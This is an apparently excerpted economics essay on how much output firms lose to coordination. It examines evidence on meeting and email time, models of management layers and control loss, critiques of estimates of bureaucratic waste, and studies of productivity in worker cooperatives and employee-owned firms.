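Calendars and email servers record how office workers spend their days, including any waste common to all firms, but they miss whatever happens outside the software. Researchers can also ask people to keep a diary or to estimate their hours in a survey. Keeping a diary takes effort, so diary samples tend to be small, and survey estimates depend on memory.

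### Hours in meetings

*Collaborating During Coronavirus* (DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues, 2020) and *Communication within Firms* (Impink, Prat and Sadun, 2021) measured meetings using calendar records that technology companies supplied. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's records of meetings on its Teams software. Other figures come from surveys by companies with products to sell. Grammarly's *The State of Business Communication* reports estimates by knowledge workers, meaning people with full-time jobs at a computer. *2026 SXSW Work Trends Report (31+ stats)* (2026), from the calendar-software company Reclaim, reports a survey conducted at an event in Texas.

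| Source | Method | People covered | Meeting hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Teams records | Office workers at 66 large firms | 5.2 |
| Grammarly | Survey | 1,001 American knowledge workers | 7.0 |
| *2026 SXSW Work Trends Report (31+ stats)* | Survey | Hundreds of people at the event | 11.8 |
| DeFilippis and colleagues | Calendars | 3.1 million people in 16 cities | 13.5 (2.7 a day) |
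| Impink and colleagues | Calendars | Employees of 102 firms | 18 (80 a month) |

Much of the difference comes from what each method counts. Teams records leave out in-person meetings. DeFilippis and colleagues' daily average covers only people who had at least one meeting that day, so 13.5 hours is too high for a typical week. Calendars include skipped meetings but omit unplanned calls, which make up 57 percent of meetings according to usage data in Microsoft's *Breaking down the infinite workday*.

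A few very long calendar entries also raise the averages. In Impink and colleagues' data, the average meeting lasted 116 minutes but the median was 79. Multiplying the median length by the median number of meetings gives about 9 hours a week, half the figure in the table. The same calculation gives roughly 15 hours for senior managers, 11 for other managers and 5 for staff who manage nobody, so a survey with many managers will show more time in meetings.

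### Email and uninterrupted work

Estimates of time spent on email can conflict even when they come from the same software company. Microsoft's usage data, as reported in NYSSCPA's *Microsoft Study* (2023), put email at 8.8 hours a week for the most active quarter of users. Dillon and colleagues found an average of 11.7 hours. Their participants used office software heavily, but the study's definition of email time probably matters too. It treats email as continuous until 15 minutes pass without the person opening a message, so someone who opens a message every ten minutes while writing a report appears to spend the whole morning on email. Grammarly's respondents estimated 5.3 hours a week.

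Estimates of uninterrupted work also depend on how it is defined. Dillon and colleagues found 26 hours a week of concentration time, or more than 5 hours a day. They counted blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email. The time-tracking company Hubstaff reported only 2 to 3 hours a day in 2026, based on more than 140,000 workers. Its definition also excludes meetings, other messages and switching between programs, according to HRTech Cube's *New Study Finds Employees Average Only 2–3 Hours of Focus Time*.

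### Why a productive firm may hold more meetings

Time spent communicating is not necessarily wasted. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) points out that specialization raises output but makes people depend on one another. A doctor who operates every day becomes a better surgeon than one who operates occasionally. But most pediatricians don't specialize in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists. Specialists do treat childhood cancer and liver disease, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble.

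In Becker and Murphy's model, net output per member of a team is

*y* = *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of specialists, *B* is output per person before coordination, and *C* is the cost of coordination per person. Both rise with *n*. The team should grow until one more specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

Suppose *B* is 10 × √*n*, and each member loses one unit of output for every colleague he has to keep in step with. The best team then has 25 members. If better communication halves the cost per colleague, the best team has 100:

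| | Working alone | Cost of 1 per colleague | Cost of 0.5 per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team size | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Output per person before coordination | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Coordination cost per person | 0 | 24 | 49.5 |
| Net output per person | 10 | 26 | 50.5 |

Easier communication nearly doubles net output, but coordination still takes up about half of what people could produce, because the team responds by specializing further. Someone who measured only the hours spent in meetings would therefore miss the improvement. Coordination's share would be smaller if specialization raised output more slowly.

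The team of 25 has a loss share of 48 percent, which implies an output multiple of 1.9. Canceling meetings would not produce this gain, because people who stopped coordinating would go back to working alone and making 10 units each. But if coordination took no time or effort, the team would grow well beyond 25 and its output would rise by more than a factor of 1.9. This matters for any group that can communicate with less time and effort than people do, as AI copies might.

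Becker and Murphy also count shirking and haggling as coordination costs, and these tend to get worse as teams grow. Conflicting aims can therefore reduce output by discouraging specialization, as well as wasting effort. Becker and Murphy observe that families in traditional societies divided their work extensively, partly because relatives cared about one another and were less inclined to shirk.

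Little data exists on communication and performance. Impink and colleagues studied firms that had just changed their chief executive. Among the 51 publicly listed firms, those whose emails and meetings increased more in the months after the change had higher stock returns over the year. A capable new chief executive could have caused both, so this is weak evidence that the extra communication helped.

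### Experiments that reduce communication

A firm could find out how much of this time is wasted by cutting meetings for a random group of employees and measuring their output. Dillon and colleagues report a trial that comes fairly close to this. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that summarizes emails and meetings and drafts text. These workers spent 1.3 hours less on email each week. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

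Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot did not change how much time people spent in meetings, although people used it more in Teams than anywhere else. They think this is because people can change how they read email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. For the median worker, only 12 percent of close colleagues had Copilot.

The email saving also depends on how email time is defined. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, found that users spent only half an hour less *reading* email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the 3.6-hour saving may be time spent on other work between checks of the inbox.

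The trial doesn't show whether the saved time became output. An extra 3.6 hours would give the average participant 13 percent more time for everything other than email. Regular Copilot users completed about 9 percent more documents, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −4 to 21 percent, which is consistent with all of the saved time becoming output or none of it. The trial also tested an early version of the tool, and it counted documents without measuring whether anyone needed them.

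The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 cut meeting time more abruptly. DeFilippis and colleagues found that people attended 13 percent more meetings, but the meetings were 20 percent shorter, so total time in meetings fell by 11.5 percent. The fall was 5.6 percent when they gave more weight to cities with more users. The time between a person's first and last message or meeting of the day grew by 48.5 minutes. The researchers had no measure of output, and the lockdowns changed too many other things to isolate the effect of shorter meetings.

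Better evidence exists for paperwork, since the German bakery chain's experiment did measure sales, and they rose when stores dropped two checklists.

### The trillion-dollar cost of miscommunication

Companies that sell communication software often publish much larger estimates of waste. Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant, put the cost of poor communication to American businesses at $1.2 trillion a year. The calculation starts with 251 business leaders, all at the level of director or above in organizations with at least 150 employees. They estimated that their teams lost an average of 7.47 hours a week to poor communication and reported an average salary of $66,967. Grammarly then assumed a 40-hour week and 100 million knowledge workers:

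(7.47 / 40) × $66,967 × 100 million ≈ $1.25 trillion.

The number of workers looks too high because it is almost two-thirds of all the jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2025, a total that includes jobs in kitchens and on building sites.

The 7.47 hours is a guess by leaders about other people's time, and the same survey gives a reason to doubt such guesses. The leaders thought their teams spent 71 percent of their time working independently, while knowledge workers said 51 percent. The difference is 8 hours a week, which is more than the loss the leaders estimated.

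The lost hours include clarifying next steps and following up with colleagues, which are ordinary parts of coordination. A manager could reduce these hours by writing more careful instructions, but the estimate doesn't subtract the time that would take. According to Grammarly's method note, published by Business Wire, the survey also did not use a probability sample, so nobody can calculate its sampling error.

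Atlassian's *How to get your team unstuck from constant miscommunication* estimates the loss at $203 billion a year, one-sixth of Grammarly's original estimate. Atlassian, which sells a tool for sending recorded video messages, used the median time that workers in a December 2025 survey said they lost interpreting unclear emails and chats, and applied it only to professional and business services. AIwire's *Grammarly and Harris Poll Find Using GenAI for Communication Could Save Up* (2024) reports Grammarly's claim that generative AI could save up to $1.6 trillion a year in communication, which is more than the total loss Grammarly originally estimated.

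Researchers can use surveys like these to learn which problems annoy people and, if the questions stay the same, whether complaints are increasing. But respondents have never seen the same firm without the problem, so their answers can't be used to measure how much more it would produce if it communicated better.

### Administration in hospitals

Administrative work is easier to measure in money than in hours, because many organizations report it as a separate cost. American hospitals' annual cost reports to the federal government include a category called "administrative and general". It covers services such as accounting, legal work and compliance, but leaves out administrative work done within clinical departments. *Who measures the measurers* (Dey, 2026) found that this category made up a median of 17.9 percent of costs at 2,142 non-profit hospitals in 2023.

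David Himmelstein and co-authors used a broader definition in a 2014 study, summarized in Canadian Doctors for Medicare's *Comparison of Hospital Administrative Costs in Eight Nations*. They divided all hospital costs between clinical and administrative functions, using accounts from 2010 or 2011. For each type of American hospital, their figure is about 7 percentage points higher than Dey's:

| American hospitals | Administrative category only, 2023 | All administrative functions, 2010–11 |
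|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 20.3% | 27.2% |
| Non-profit | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| Public | 15.4% | 22.8% |

Other analyses of the cost reports give very different results. One by the research company Trilliant Health put administrative costs at 199 percent of the cost of direct patient care, according to HFMA's *Administrative costs outpace direct patient care at US hospitals* (2025). Penn LDI's *Fixing the Bill* reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors examined the reports of more than 5,600 hospitals and concluded that the data are inadequate for comparing hospitals or targeting cuts.

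The administrative share at Dey's non-profit hospitals ranged from 12.4 percent at the 10th percentile to 25.1 percent at the 90th. Dey blames weak oversight of administrators, arguing that the shares would not vary so much if patient care dictated them. But Dey did not adjust for how sick the patients were or how much teaching each hospital did. A low share could also mean that nurses do paperwork that clerks do at other hospitals.

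The comparison between countries suggests a different cause, the way hospitals are paid. Administration took up 25.3 percent of hospital costs in the United States, 12.4 percent in Canada and 11.6 percent in Scotland. Canadian and Scottish hospitals receive a lump sum each year, while American hospitals have to bill many insurers for each patient or treatment. If American hospitals cut their share to Canada's and spent the savings on care, the same budget would pay for 17 percent more care. Sharing goals within a hospital would not produce these savings, because staff would still have to bill the insurers.

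## Management layers and the costs of size

A hospital's accounts record what its administrators cost, but not how much of the director's plan fails to reach the wards. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical control and optimum firm size* (1967) that such losses limit how large a firm can grow. A manager can direct only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels of management. Each new level is another point where instructions can be distorted on the way down and information on the way up.

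Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drew a recognizable cat (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). People in these chains often believed they had changed nothing important. Williamson used the term control loss for the part of a superior's intention that disappears at each level. He thought it would occur even if everyone in the firm had the same aims, and that conflicting aims would make it worse.

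### Williamson's model

Suppose each manager directs *s* subordinates, and each level carries out a fraction *a* of what the level above intended. After *m* steps down from the top, the firm has *s*^*m* workers, and its effective output is

(*a* × *s*)^*m*,

where one unit is what a perfectly directed worker would produce. With seven subordinates per manager, six steps reach 117,649 workers. If *a* is 0.95, they produce as much as 86,500 perfectly directed workers would. If *a* is 0.90, they produce as much as 62,500.

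| Steps from the top | Workers (*s* = 7) | Intention left if *a* = 0.95 | Intention left if *a* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 2,401 | 81% | 66% |
| 6 | 117,649 | 74% | 53% |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | 66% | 43% |

The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, so the loss builds up slowly. With *a* at 0.90, output per worker falls by 10 percent each time the firm grows sevenfold. That is less than 4 percent per doubling, whether from 100 workers to 200 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

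Small differences in *a* nevertheless have a large effect on a firm's most profitable size. Suppose a perfectly directed worker produces twice his wage, and each level earns 50 percent more than the one below. If *a* is 0.90, the firm makes the most profit with four steps and 2,401 workers. If *a* is 0.95, it makes the most with eight steps and almost 5.8 million workers. Yet both firms lose about 34 percent of their potential output. The firm with better control uses it to grow, much as Becker and Murphy's teams specialize further when communication gets easier. Measured control loss could therefore be similar in firms with very different values of *a*.

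The model takes *a* as given and assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. In practice, an engineer who receives a garbled order may see that it makes no sense and call the person who wrote it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend the assumption and even argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation of one boss and one honest worker, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight runs out of ten. But it collapsed only after they changed an earlier version to assume that a poor question gets a disproportionately poor answer, so the simulation is weak evidence about real firms.

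### Whether shirking limits size

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied to Williamson in 1978 that shirking need not limit the size of a firm. Mookherjee (2009) sets out their argument in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of such models. An owner checks on her workers at random moments and docks the pay of anyone she catches idling. The more workers she has, the less often she checks each one, so she can run only a small firm by herself. To expand, she hires supervisors and checks on them in the same way, as often as she used to check on the workers. The supervisors then work as hard as the original workers did, and so do the people they supervise. If running the small firm earned her more than doing the work herself, adding a level of supervisors will also raise her profit, as will each further level. The share of working time lost to shirking is no larger in a firm of 100,000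 than in a firm of ten.

The argument depends on people not knowing exactly when someone is watching. If they know, they work only at those times, so each worker needs a supervisor for every hour he works, and each supervisor needs another. The owner must then watch for as many hours as her workers work in total, which limits the firm to what she can oversee in a week.

In Williamson's model, a manager's failings reduce output directly, while in Calvo and Wellisz's they matter only if the workers below start to slack off. In 1994, Yingyi Qian restored the direct effect and again found a limit to size. Mookherjee objects that Qian does not explain what managers do, apart from supervising, that would give their effort this effect. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 1981 paper that they say refuted Calvo and Wellisz's theory mathematically, but Mookherjee reports that the result holds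 in several more realistic versions of the model.

All these versions can fail if supervisors lie. A worker caught idling has a reason to bribe the supervisor, and Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that preventing such deals costs the owner money. The owner has to reward supervisors for reporting bad news, and may also have to weaken workers' incentives so that they gain less from a bribe. Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps explain why larger organizations tend to be less productive, but says that economists still lack a workable model of how collusion limits the size of organizations.

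McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, do find a limit to size, because people at each level profit from what only they know. As a simplified example, suppose a repair is worth $100 to an owner and would cost the mechanic between $0 and $100 in time and trouble, with every amount equally likely. Only the mechanic knows the true cost. Every repair is worth doing, but the owner makes the most money by offering $50, which the mechanic accepts half the time. Now suppose the owner deals only with a manager, who keeps whatever he doesn't pay the mechanic. The owner's best offer is still $50, but the manager's best offer to the mechanic is $25, so only a quarter of the repairs get done. A second manager in between would reduce that to an eighth.

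The money the manager keeps is a transfer, and the loss is the value of the repairs that nobody does. Without a manager, that loss is 25 percent of the possible gain, and with one manager it is 56 percent. The example is extreme, because real owners can usually find out what their managers pay for work. Mookherjee shows that an owner who can do this can avoid the extra loss with a suitable contract, provided that the manager signs it before he learns the mechanic's cost and doesn't mind the risk of losing money. Few employees would accept such a contract. If all three people had the same aims, the mechanic would say what the repair would cost him, and every repair would go ahead. Shared aims would not, however, prevent the kind of copying errors that changed Bartlett's owl as it passed from person to person.

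### Layers that pass problems upward

Some management layers would be useful even if nobody shirked or hid anything. In Garicano (2000), *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest to specialists, whose knowledge would be wasted on routine ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

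Ide and Talamàs (2025) use a simple version of this model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. A worker can solve a fraction *z* of the problems he meets. Each question he asks takes up a fraction *h* of the time in which he would do one job, so a specialist can serve

*n* = 1/(*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. If workers can solve 80 percent of their problems and a question takes a tenth of the time of a job, one specialist can serve 50 of them. If she can solve 95 percent of all problems, the 51 people complete 47.5 jobs together. Working separately, they would complete about 41. Adding a layer has raised output by 16 percent, although the specialist finishes no jobs of her own.

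The formula also gives a reason not to judge a firm by its span of control, the number of people who report to each manager. If training let the workers solve 90 percent of their problems, the same specialist could serve 100 of them. A firm with few managers may have less bureaucracy, or it may have better-trained workers or easier problems.

When Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model, they find that a firm would never use the same AI in both layers, because a copy serving as the specialist would know only what the copies asking it for help already knew. This removes one reason for having layers, though a company with a choice of AI models might still send hard problems from a cheap one to an expensive one. Copies with identical knowledge would also still have to divide a large project into parts and fit the parts together.

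### What flattening changed

Large American companies have removed management layers near the top. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf used job descriptions from more than 300 of these companies to measure the change. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

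Later work by Wulf and others suggests that this was closer to centralization than to chief executives handing over power. *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (2014), by Maria Guadalupe, Hongyi Li and Wulf, found that the number of chief executives' direct reports had doubled from five to ten by the mid-2000s. About three-quarters of the additions were heads of functions such as finance, who set policy for the whole company, rather than heads of separate businesses. Headquarters had apparently taken on more of the coordination.

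The management writer Gary Hamel calculated that managers, supervisors and administrators made up 17.6 percent of American workers in 2014. By 2018 their share had risen to 18.4 percent, according to The Irish Times' *How we can dismantle bureaucracy and empower employees*.

Better evidence on how a management layer affects output comes from Portugal, where Lorenzo Caliendo, Giordano Mion and co-authors had data on both the prices manufacturers charged and the quantities they sold. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (2020) estimates that when growth leads a firm to add a layer, the physical output it gets from given inputs rises by about 6 percent. Its productivity measured in revenue falls by about 3 percent, because it has to cut its price to sell the extra output. A researcher with only sales figures would conclude that the new managers had made the firm less efficient.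 The estimate covers firms that had reason to add a layer, so other firms might not benefit from one. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, say the evidence on such models is still at an early stage but has so far supported them.

### Whether larger firms are less productive

Big firms generally don't do visibly worse than small ones, though one might expect them to if control loss were large. F. M. Scherer and David Ross, as cited in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, found that efficiency in an industry is similar over a wide range of firm sizes. In *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (2013), Eric Bartelsman, John Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta found that larger firms in American manufacturing tend to be more productive. Output per worker in the average industry was about 50 percent higher than it would have been if workers had been spread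 among its firms at random.

Comparing output per worker at large and small firms can understate the cost of size, because firms don't become large at random. Suppose one small firm produces $100,000 per worker, and another produces $150,000 because it has an excellent product. The better firm attracts customers and grows until control loss takes a quarter of its output per worker. It still produces $112,500 per worker, 12.5 percent more than the small firm, although size has cost it 25 percent. A bad firm that grew large would probably shrink or go bankrupt before anyone measured it. Large firms also tend to have more machinery per worker, and some can charge higher prices, both of which raise their measured output per worker.

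Eastern Europe provides a test of this explanation. Bartelsman and co-authors found almost no connection between size and productivity there in the early 1990s, when planners had only recently stopped deciding which factories would be big. The connection appeared over the following decade, as competition began to sort good firms from bad ones. So the success of large American firms shows only that their control loss is smaller than their advantages, not that it is small.

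### The $3 trillion estimate

Hamel and Zanini (2016) tried to estimate the cost of excess management in *The $3 Trillion Prize for Busting Bureaucracy (and how to claim it)*. They began with the 23.8 million managers, supervisors and administrators in the United States in 2014, or one for every 4.7 other workers. A few unusual companies seemed to operate with far fewer, so they assumed that one for every ten would be enough. That ratio would free 12.5 million people.

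Hamel and Zanini then added the time that everyone else spends on internal rules. A Deloitte survey of 137 Australian businesses had put this at 16 percent of working time. The businesses judged between 12 and 24 percent of the rules to be unnecessary or of little value. At the midpoint of 18 percent, the 111 million other American workers would waste 3.2 million years of work annually. Hamel and Zanini thought executives had understated the problem, so they raised the wasted share to 50 percent, which gives 8.9 million years. Together with the surplus managers, that makes 21.4 million people "creating little or no economic value". If each of them produced $141,000 a year, the average for everyone else, output would grow by $3 trillion, or 17 percent.

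Even the number of managers is uncertain. One government survey of workers puts managers and administrators at 21 percent of the workforce, while another, of employers, puts them at 14 percent. Hamel and Zanini averaged the two figures for each occupation. By their method, moving to one manager for every ten workers would free 17.7 million people using the higher figure and 7.3 million using the lower.

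The ten-to-one ratio comes from about half a dozen admired organizations, and Hamel and Zanini don't report the ratio for each of them. Their most striking case is a General Electric engine plant in Durham, North Carolina, where more than 300 technicians had a single supervisor and were more than twice as productive as workers at similar GE plants. They also cite the steelmaker Nucor, whose revenue per employee was nearly twice that of US Steel. But Nucor mostly melts scrap, while US Steel at the time made most of its steel from ore, which takes more stages and more people. Companies like these also invest heavily in their workers' skills, and in Garicano's model skilled workers need fewer managers. Hamel and Zanini concede that most of these companies started out with few managers. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished its managers all at once, and 30 percent of its staff left in 2015.

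A bigger problem is that Hamel and Zanini count the managers' hours as saved but don't subtract the hours that teams now spend managing themselves. They write that in their model companies the work of managing "has been distributed to the periphery", where teams do their own hiring, planning and training. If the 111 million other workers each spent two hours a week on such tasks, that would use up 5.6 million years of work, almost half of the saving from having fewer managers.

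The table recalculates the gain for a workforce of 146 million, which includes the self-employed:

| Assumptions | Workers freed | Gain in output (calculated) | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel and Zanini's own | 21.4 million | $3.0 trillion | 1.17 |
| 18 percent of time on internal rules wasted, not 50 | 15.7 million | $2.1 trillion | 1.12 |
| The same, with two hours a week of self-management | 10.1 million | $1.3 trillion | 1.07 |
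| 18 percent wasted, and no surplus managers | 3.2 million | $0.4 trillion | 1.02 |

All four rows assume that the freed workers would be as productive as everyone else from the start, but they would need equipment and buildings too. If output rises by about 0.6 percent for each extra 1 percent of labor, a common rule of thumb, even the first row's gain would be less than $1.8 trillion until investment caught up.

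The calculation also treats the surplus managers as producing nothing, whereas Lazear and colleagues found that an average boss added more output than an average worker. A reader who commented on Hamel (2016), *Bureaucracy's $3 Trillion Price Tag*, reported seeing several campaigns to cut bureaucracy. Each removed people whose job titles looked dispensable, and six months later the organization was worse off because some of them were the ones who knew whom to ask.

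## Cooperatives and employee-owned firms

If conflict between owners and workers wastes output, firms owned by their workers should waste less. In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm, usually elect its board with one vote each, and share its profits. This is meant to remove the conflict throughout the firm, not only at the top, as when a sole owner manages his own firm. No other common kind of firm aligns the interests of owners and workers so closely. Cooperatives are still a weak test of whether shared goals reduce waste, because each member has to split whatever he adds with all his colleagues.

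### Free riding

Suppose another hour of work would add $60 to a cooperative's profits and cost the member who does it $20 in tiredness and lost free time. With *n* equal owners, he keeps 1/*n* of the $60:

| What one member gains or loses | 10 owners | 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Only he works the extra hour | −$14.00 | −$19.94 |
| Everyone works it | +$40.00 | +$40.00 |
| Everyone except him works it | +$54.00 | +$59.94 |

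If all the members worked the hour, each would be $40 better off, but each gains even more by leaving the work to the others, which economists call free riding. The rule for a sharecropper applies here, with much smaller shares. A member of the larger firm stops working when another dollar's worth of effort would still add almost $1,000 of output.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that most firms have a boss because, when people produce something together, nobody can tell from the output who slacked, so somebody has to watch. In their view, the watcher will do this properly if he is the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid, but not if he has to share the proceeds with everyone he watches. According to *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel 1995), Alchian and Demsetz expected cooperatives mainly where watching is difficult anyway.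 An overseer can easily tell whether dockers are loading a truck, but not whether a lawyer is thinking hard about a case.

Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no way of dividing the profits among members removes the incentive to slack. To give each of ten members the full reward for effort, the firm would have to raise everyone's pay by $60 whenever output rose by $60, since it can't tell whose effort was responsible. It would then pay out $600 for every extra $60 it earned. An outsider could solve this by holding the money, letting the members divide all of it if they reached the output that proper effort produces and keeping all of it if they fell short. A member who slacked would then lose his whole income. Co-owners can't credibly threaten themselves this way, because after a bad year they would rather divide what there is.

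Defenders of cooperatives argue that members monitor one another. A member at the next machine sees more than a supervisor who walks past twice a day, and loses money when a colleague slacks off. Members may also share what they know more readily. An employee who finds a faster method might keep quiet for fear that managers will raise the quota, but a member has less to fear from managers he or she helps elect.

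Members can free ride on monitoring their colleagues too. A member who stops a colleague from wasting $600 gains $60 in a firm of ten and 60 cents in a firm of 1,000. Mutual monitoring can therefore work in a large firm only if speaking up takes little effort and carries little risk, or if people do it for reasons other than money.

### Plywood mills in Washington State

Cooperatives and ordinary companies made plywood in Washington State for decades, using nearly identical machinery. Craig and Pencavel collected records from 34 mills for every other year from 1968 to 1986. Seven were cooperatives, 19 were unionized companies and eight were non-union companies. Craig and Pencavel estimated that, with the same labor, logs and equipment, the cooperatives would produce 6 to 14 percent more than the companies.

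Craig and Pencavel consider this difference minor, and it is also uncertain. In a simpler version of the comparison, the cooperatives were 13 to 15 percent ahead of the non-union mills, but chance could explain that gap. An earlier study by Katrina and Matthew Berman, which did not account for the logs each mill used, found that cooperatives produced about 19 percent less.

The cooperatives got roughly 40 percent more plywood from each log than the non-union mills did, but no more from each hour of work. Members may have taken more care to avoid waste. But cooperatives also tended to cut pay rather than jobs when prices fell, so they may instead have had more hours to spend on each log.

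The difference in supervision was much clearer. A 1986 survey by Edward Greenberg, which Craig and Pencavel cite, found six or seven supervisors per shift in conventional mills and one or two in cooperatives. When one cooperative became an ordinary company, it quadrupled the number of supervisors. In a mill with 250 workers on three shifts, five fewer supervisors per shift would free 15 people, or 6 percent of the workforce. Members evidently did some of the supervising themselves, and they watched the managers too. One manager whose mill had stopped being a cooperative recalled having had "250 bosses".

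Ownership did not make members careful about everything. The cooperatives had the worst accident rates in the industry. Members reported injuries more readily, but another researcher who studied the mills thought this explained only part of the difference and that safety was a low priority.

### French cooperatives and Italian buyouts

Seven mills in one industry are a small sample. *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2012) used records of about 7,000 French firms a year, some 500 of them cooperatives, in ten industries. It compared the two groups within each industry rather than matching firms in pairs, and allowed for differences in capital and staff. In most industries, it found no significant difference in productivity. Using a method that allows for firms hiring and investing more when they are doing well, it found cooperatives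 about 18 percent more productive in paper and wood and 7 percent more productive in printing, with no clear difference in two other industries. The paper and wood sample had only 13 cooperatives with at least 20 employees, although the 18 percent estimate also used smaller ones.

Fakhfakh and colleagues also calculated what cooperatives and conventional firms would each produce if they organized work the way the other does. They concluded that conventional firms in several industries would benefit from copying the cooperatives. But some of these calculations can't be right. In transport, where they had data on 22 cooperatives, the figures imply that conventional firms would produce more than 100 times as much by copying them.

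*Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) studies Italian workers who bought their firm's assets when the owners wanted to close it. It compares these buyouts with similar firms that restructured in the same year under ordinary owners. Value added per worker rose 14 percent more after a worker buyout, but the study had financial records for only 34 buyouts, so this could be chance. The new cooperatives were 30 percent more likely to have no managers. They cut basic wages by 9 percent on average, and by more for the best paid, although profit shares may have made up the difference.

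Employment fell by 36 percent in the first year, probably because many workers quit, and recovered within two years as the cooperatives hired new people. Those who stayed had to put their unemployment benefits into the new firm, so they were presumably more committed than those who left. Any gain in productivity may therefore be partly due to which workers stayed. Benveniste found the same narrowing of pay among workers who stayed throughout, so the wage results, at least, do not depend on departures.

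### Employee share plans

Far more Americans own part of their employer through an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement trust that holds company shares for them, than through a worker cooperative. An ESOP usually gives employees little say in running the company. According to Rutgers' *Employee Share Ownership and Labor Productivity* (2026), past research mostly covered listed companies, where employees own 2 to 3 percent of the shares on average. But more than 90 percent of ESOPs are in companies without widely traded shares. The study links Census surveys of American factories from 2010 and 2015 to pension records, and reports that adopting an ESOP raised labor productivity by 5.6 to 6.7 percent, or by 13 percent in workplaces that also had broad-based group performance pay.

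Companies choose when to adopt a share plan, and may do so when they expect to grow or are making other changes. Each worker also receives only a tiny part of any profit they add. If 1,000 employees together own 5 percent of a company, a worker who adds $100 to its profits gains half a cent. If share plans do raise productivity, they must do so mostly through goodwill, pressure from colleagues or better management.

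Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that employee share plans covering less than 5 percent of a company's shares benefited both workers and shareholders in companies of moderate size. The effects were weaker in companies with too many employees to keep free riding in check. Larger plans, which should have stronger effects, did little on average because companies often adopted them for other reasons, such as saving cash by paying workers in shares or keeping shares away from a hostile bidder. Plans adopted to block a bidder protect managers from takeover, and earlier research linked such protection to lower productivity.

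Studies find, on average, a small positive association between worker participation and productivity. Doucouliagos combined 43 studies in *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* and found that profit sharing, worker ownership and a say in decisions were all associated with higher productivity, while laws requiring worker representation were associated with lower productivity. The associations for profit sharing and share ownership were stronger in cooperatives than in conventional firms, perhaps because cooperative members can act on what they notice.

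*Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) covered 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. If between a tenth and a half of the firms were employee-owned, and productivity varied as much as it does among American factories, employee-owned firms would be 2 or 3 percent more productive. This conversion is rough because the studies measured performance in several ways. IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?* reaches a similar conclusion from more than 100 studies, and warns that causation is hard to establish.

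### Why cooperatives are rare

France had about 1,900 worker cooperatives in 2008, less than 0.2 percent of firms with employees. If cooperatives are at least as productive as other firms, one might expect them to be more common. They may form only where they work unusually well, in which case their results would be a poor guide to other firms. They may also attract unusually hardworking people, an advantage that would disappear if every firm were a cooperative.

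Craig and Pencavel found little evidence that the plywood mills became cooperatives because the form suited them especially well. Many founders were copying a successful local example, and some took over old mills whose owners had been losing money. But some of the most successful cooperatives did not remain cooperatives. Olympia Veneer, the first, bought back the shares of members who left until only a few of its workers were owners, and was sold to a corporation in the 1950s. French law makes such sales very difficult, so the French results are less likely to leave out the most successful cooperatives.

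Raising capital is an obvious obstacle for cooperatives. A share in a profitable plywood cooperative could cost more than $80,000 in the 1980s, and a member whose mill closed lost both his job and his savings. Lenders found cooperatives slow to deal with, since a banker might have to explain a loan to the board and then to a meeting of all the owners. But capital can't be the only obstacle. The average French member had only about €6,300 invested in 2006, and French cooperatives expanded their capital at least as fast as conventional firms. Another obstacle may be that people with a valuable business idea would have to share its profits with everyone they hired, so they would rather start an ordinary company.

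Members also have to agree with one another. A member about to retire may prefer a payout over buying a new lathe, and skilled members may want higher pay than the rest. Craig and Pencavel think such disputes are less common when members share a background, as the Scandinavian founders of Olympia Veneer did. A taxi cooperative in Boston, founded largely by Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe, declined partly because later arrivals from the Soviet Union cared more about quick earnings than long-term investment. In San Francisco, the Italian owners of cooperative garbage companies resisted the growing presence of Black and Hispanic workers and later faced a discrimination suit.

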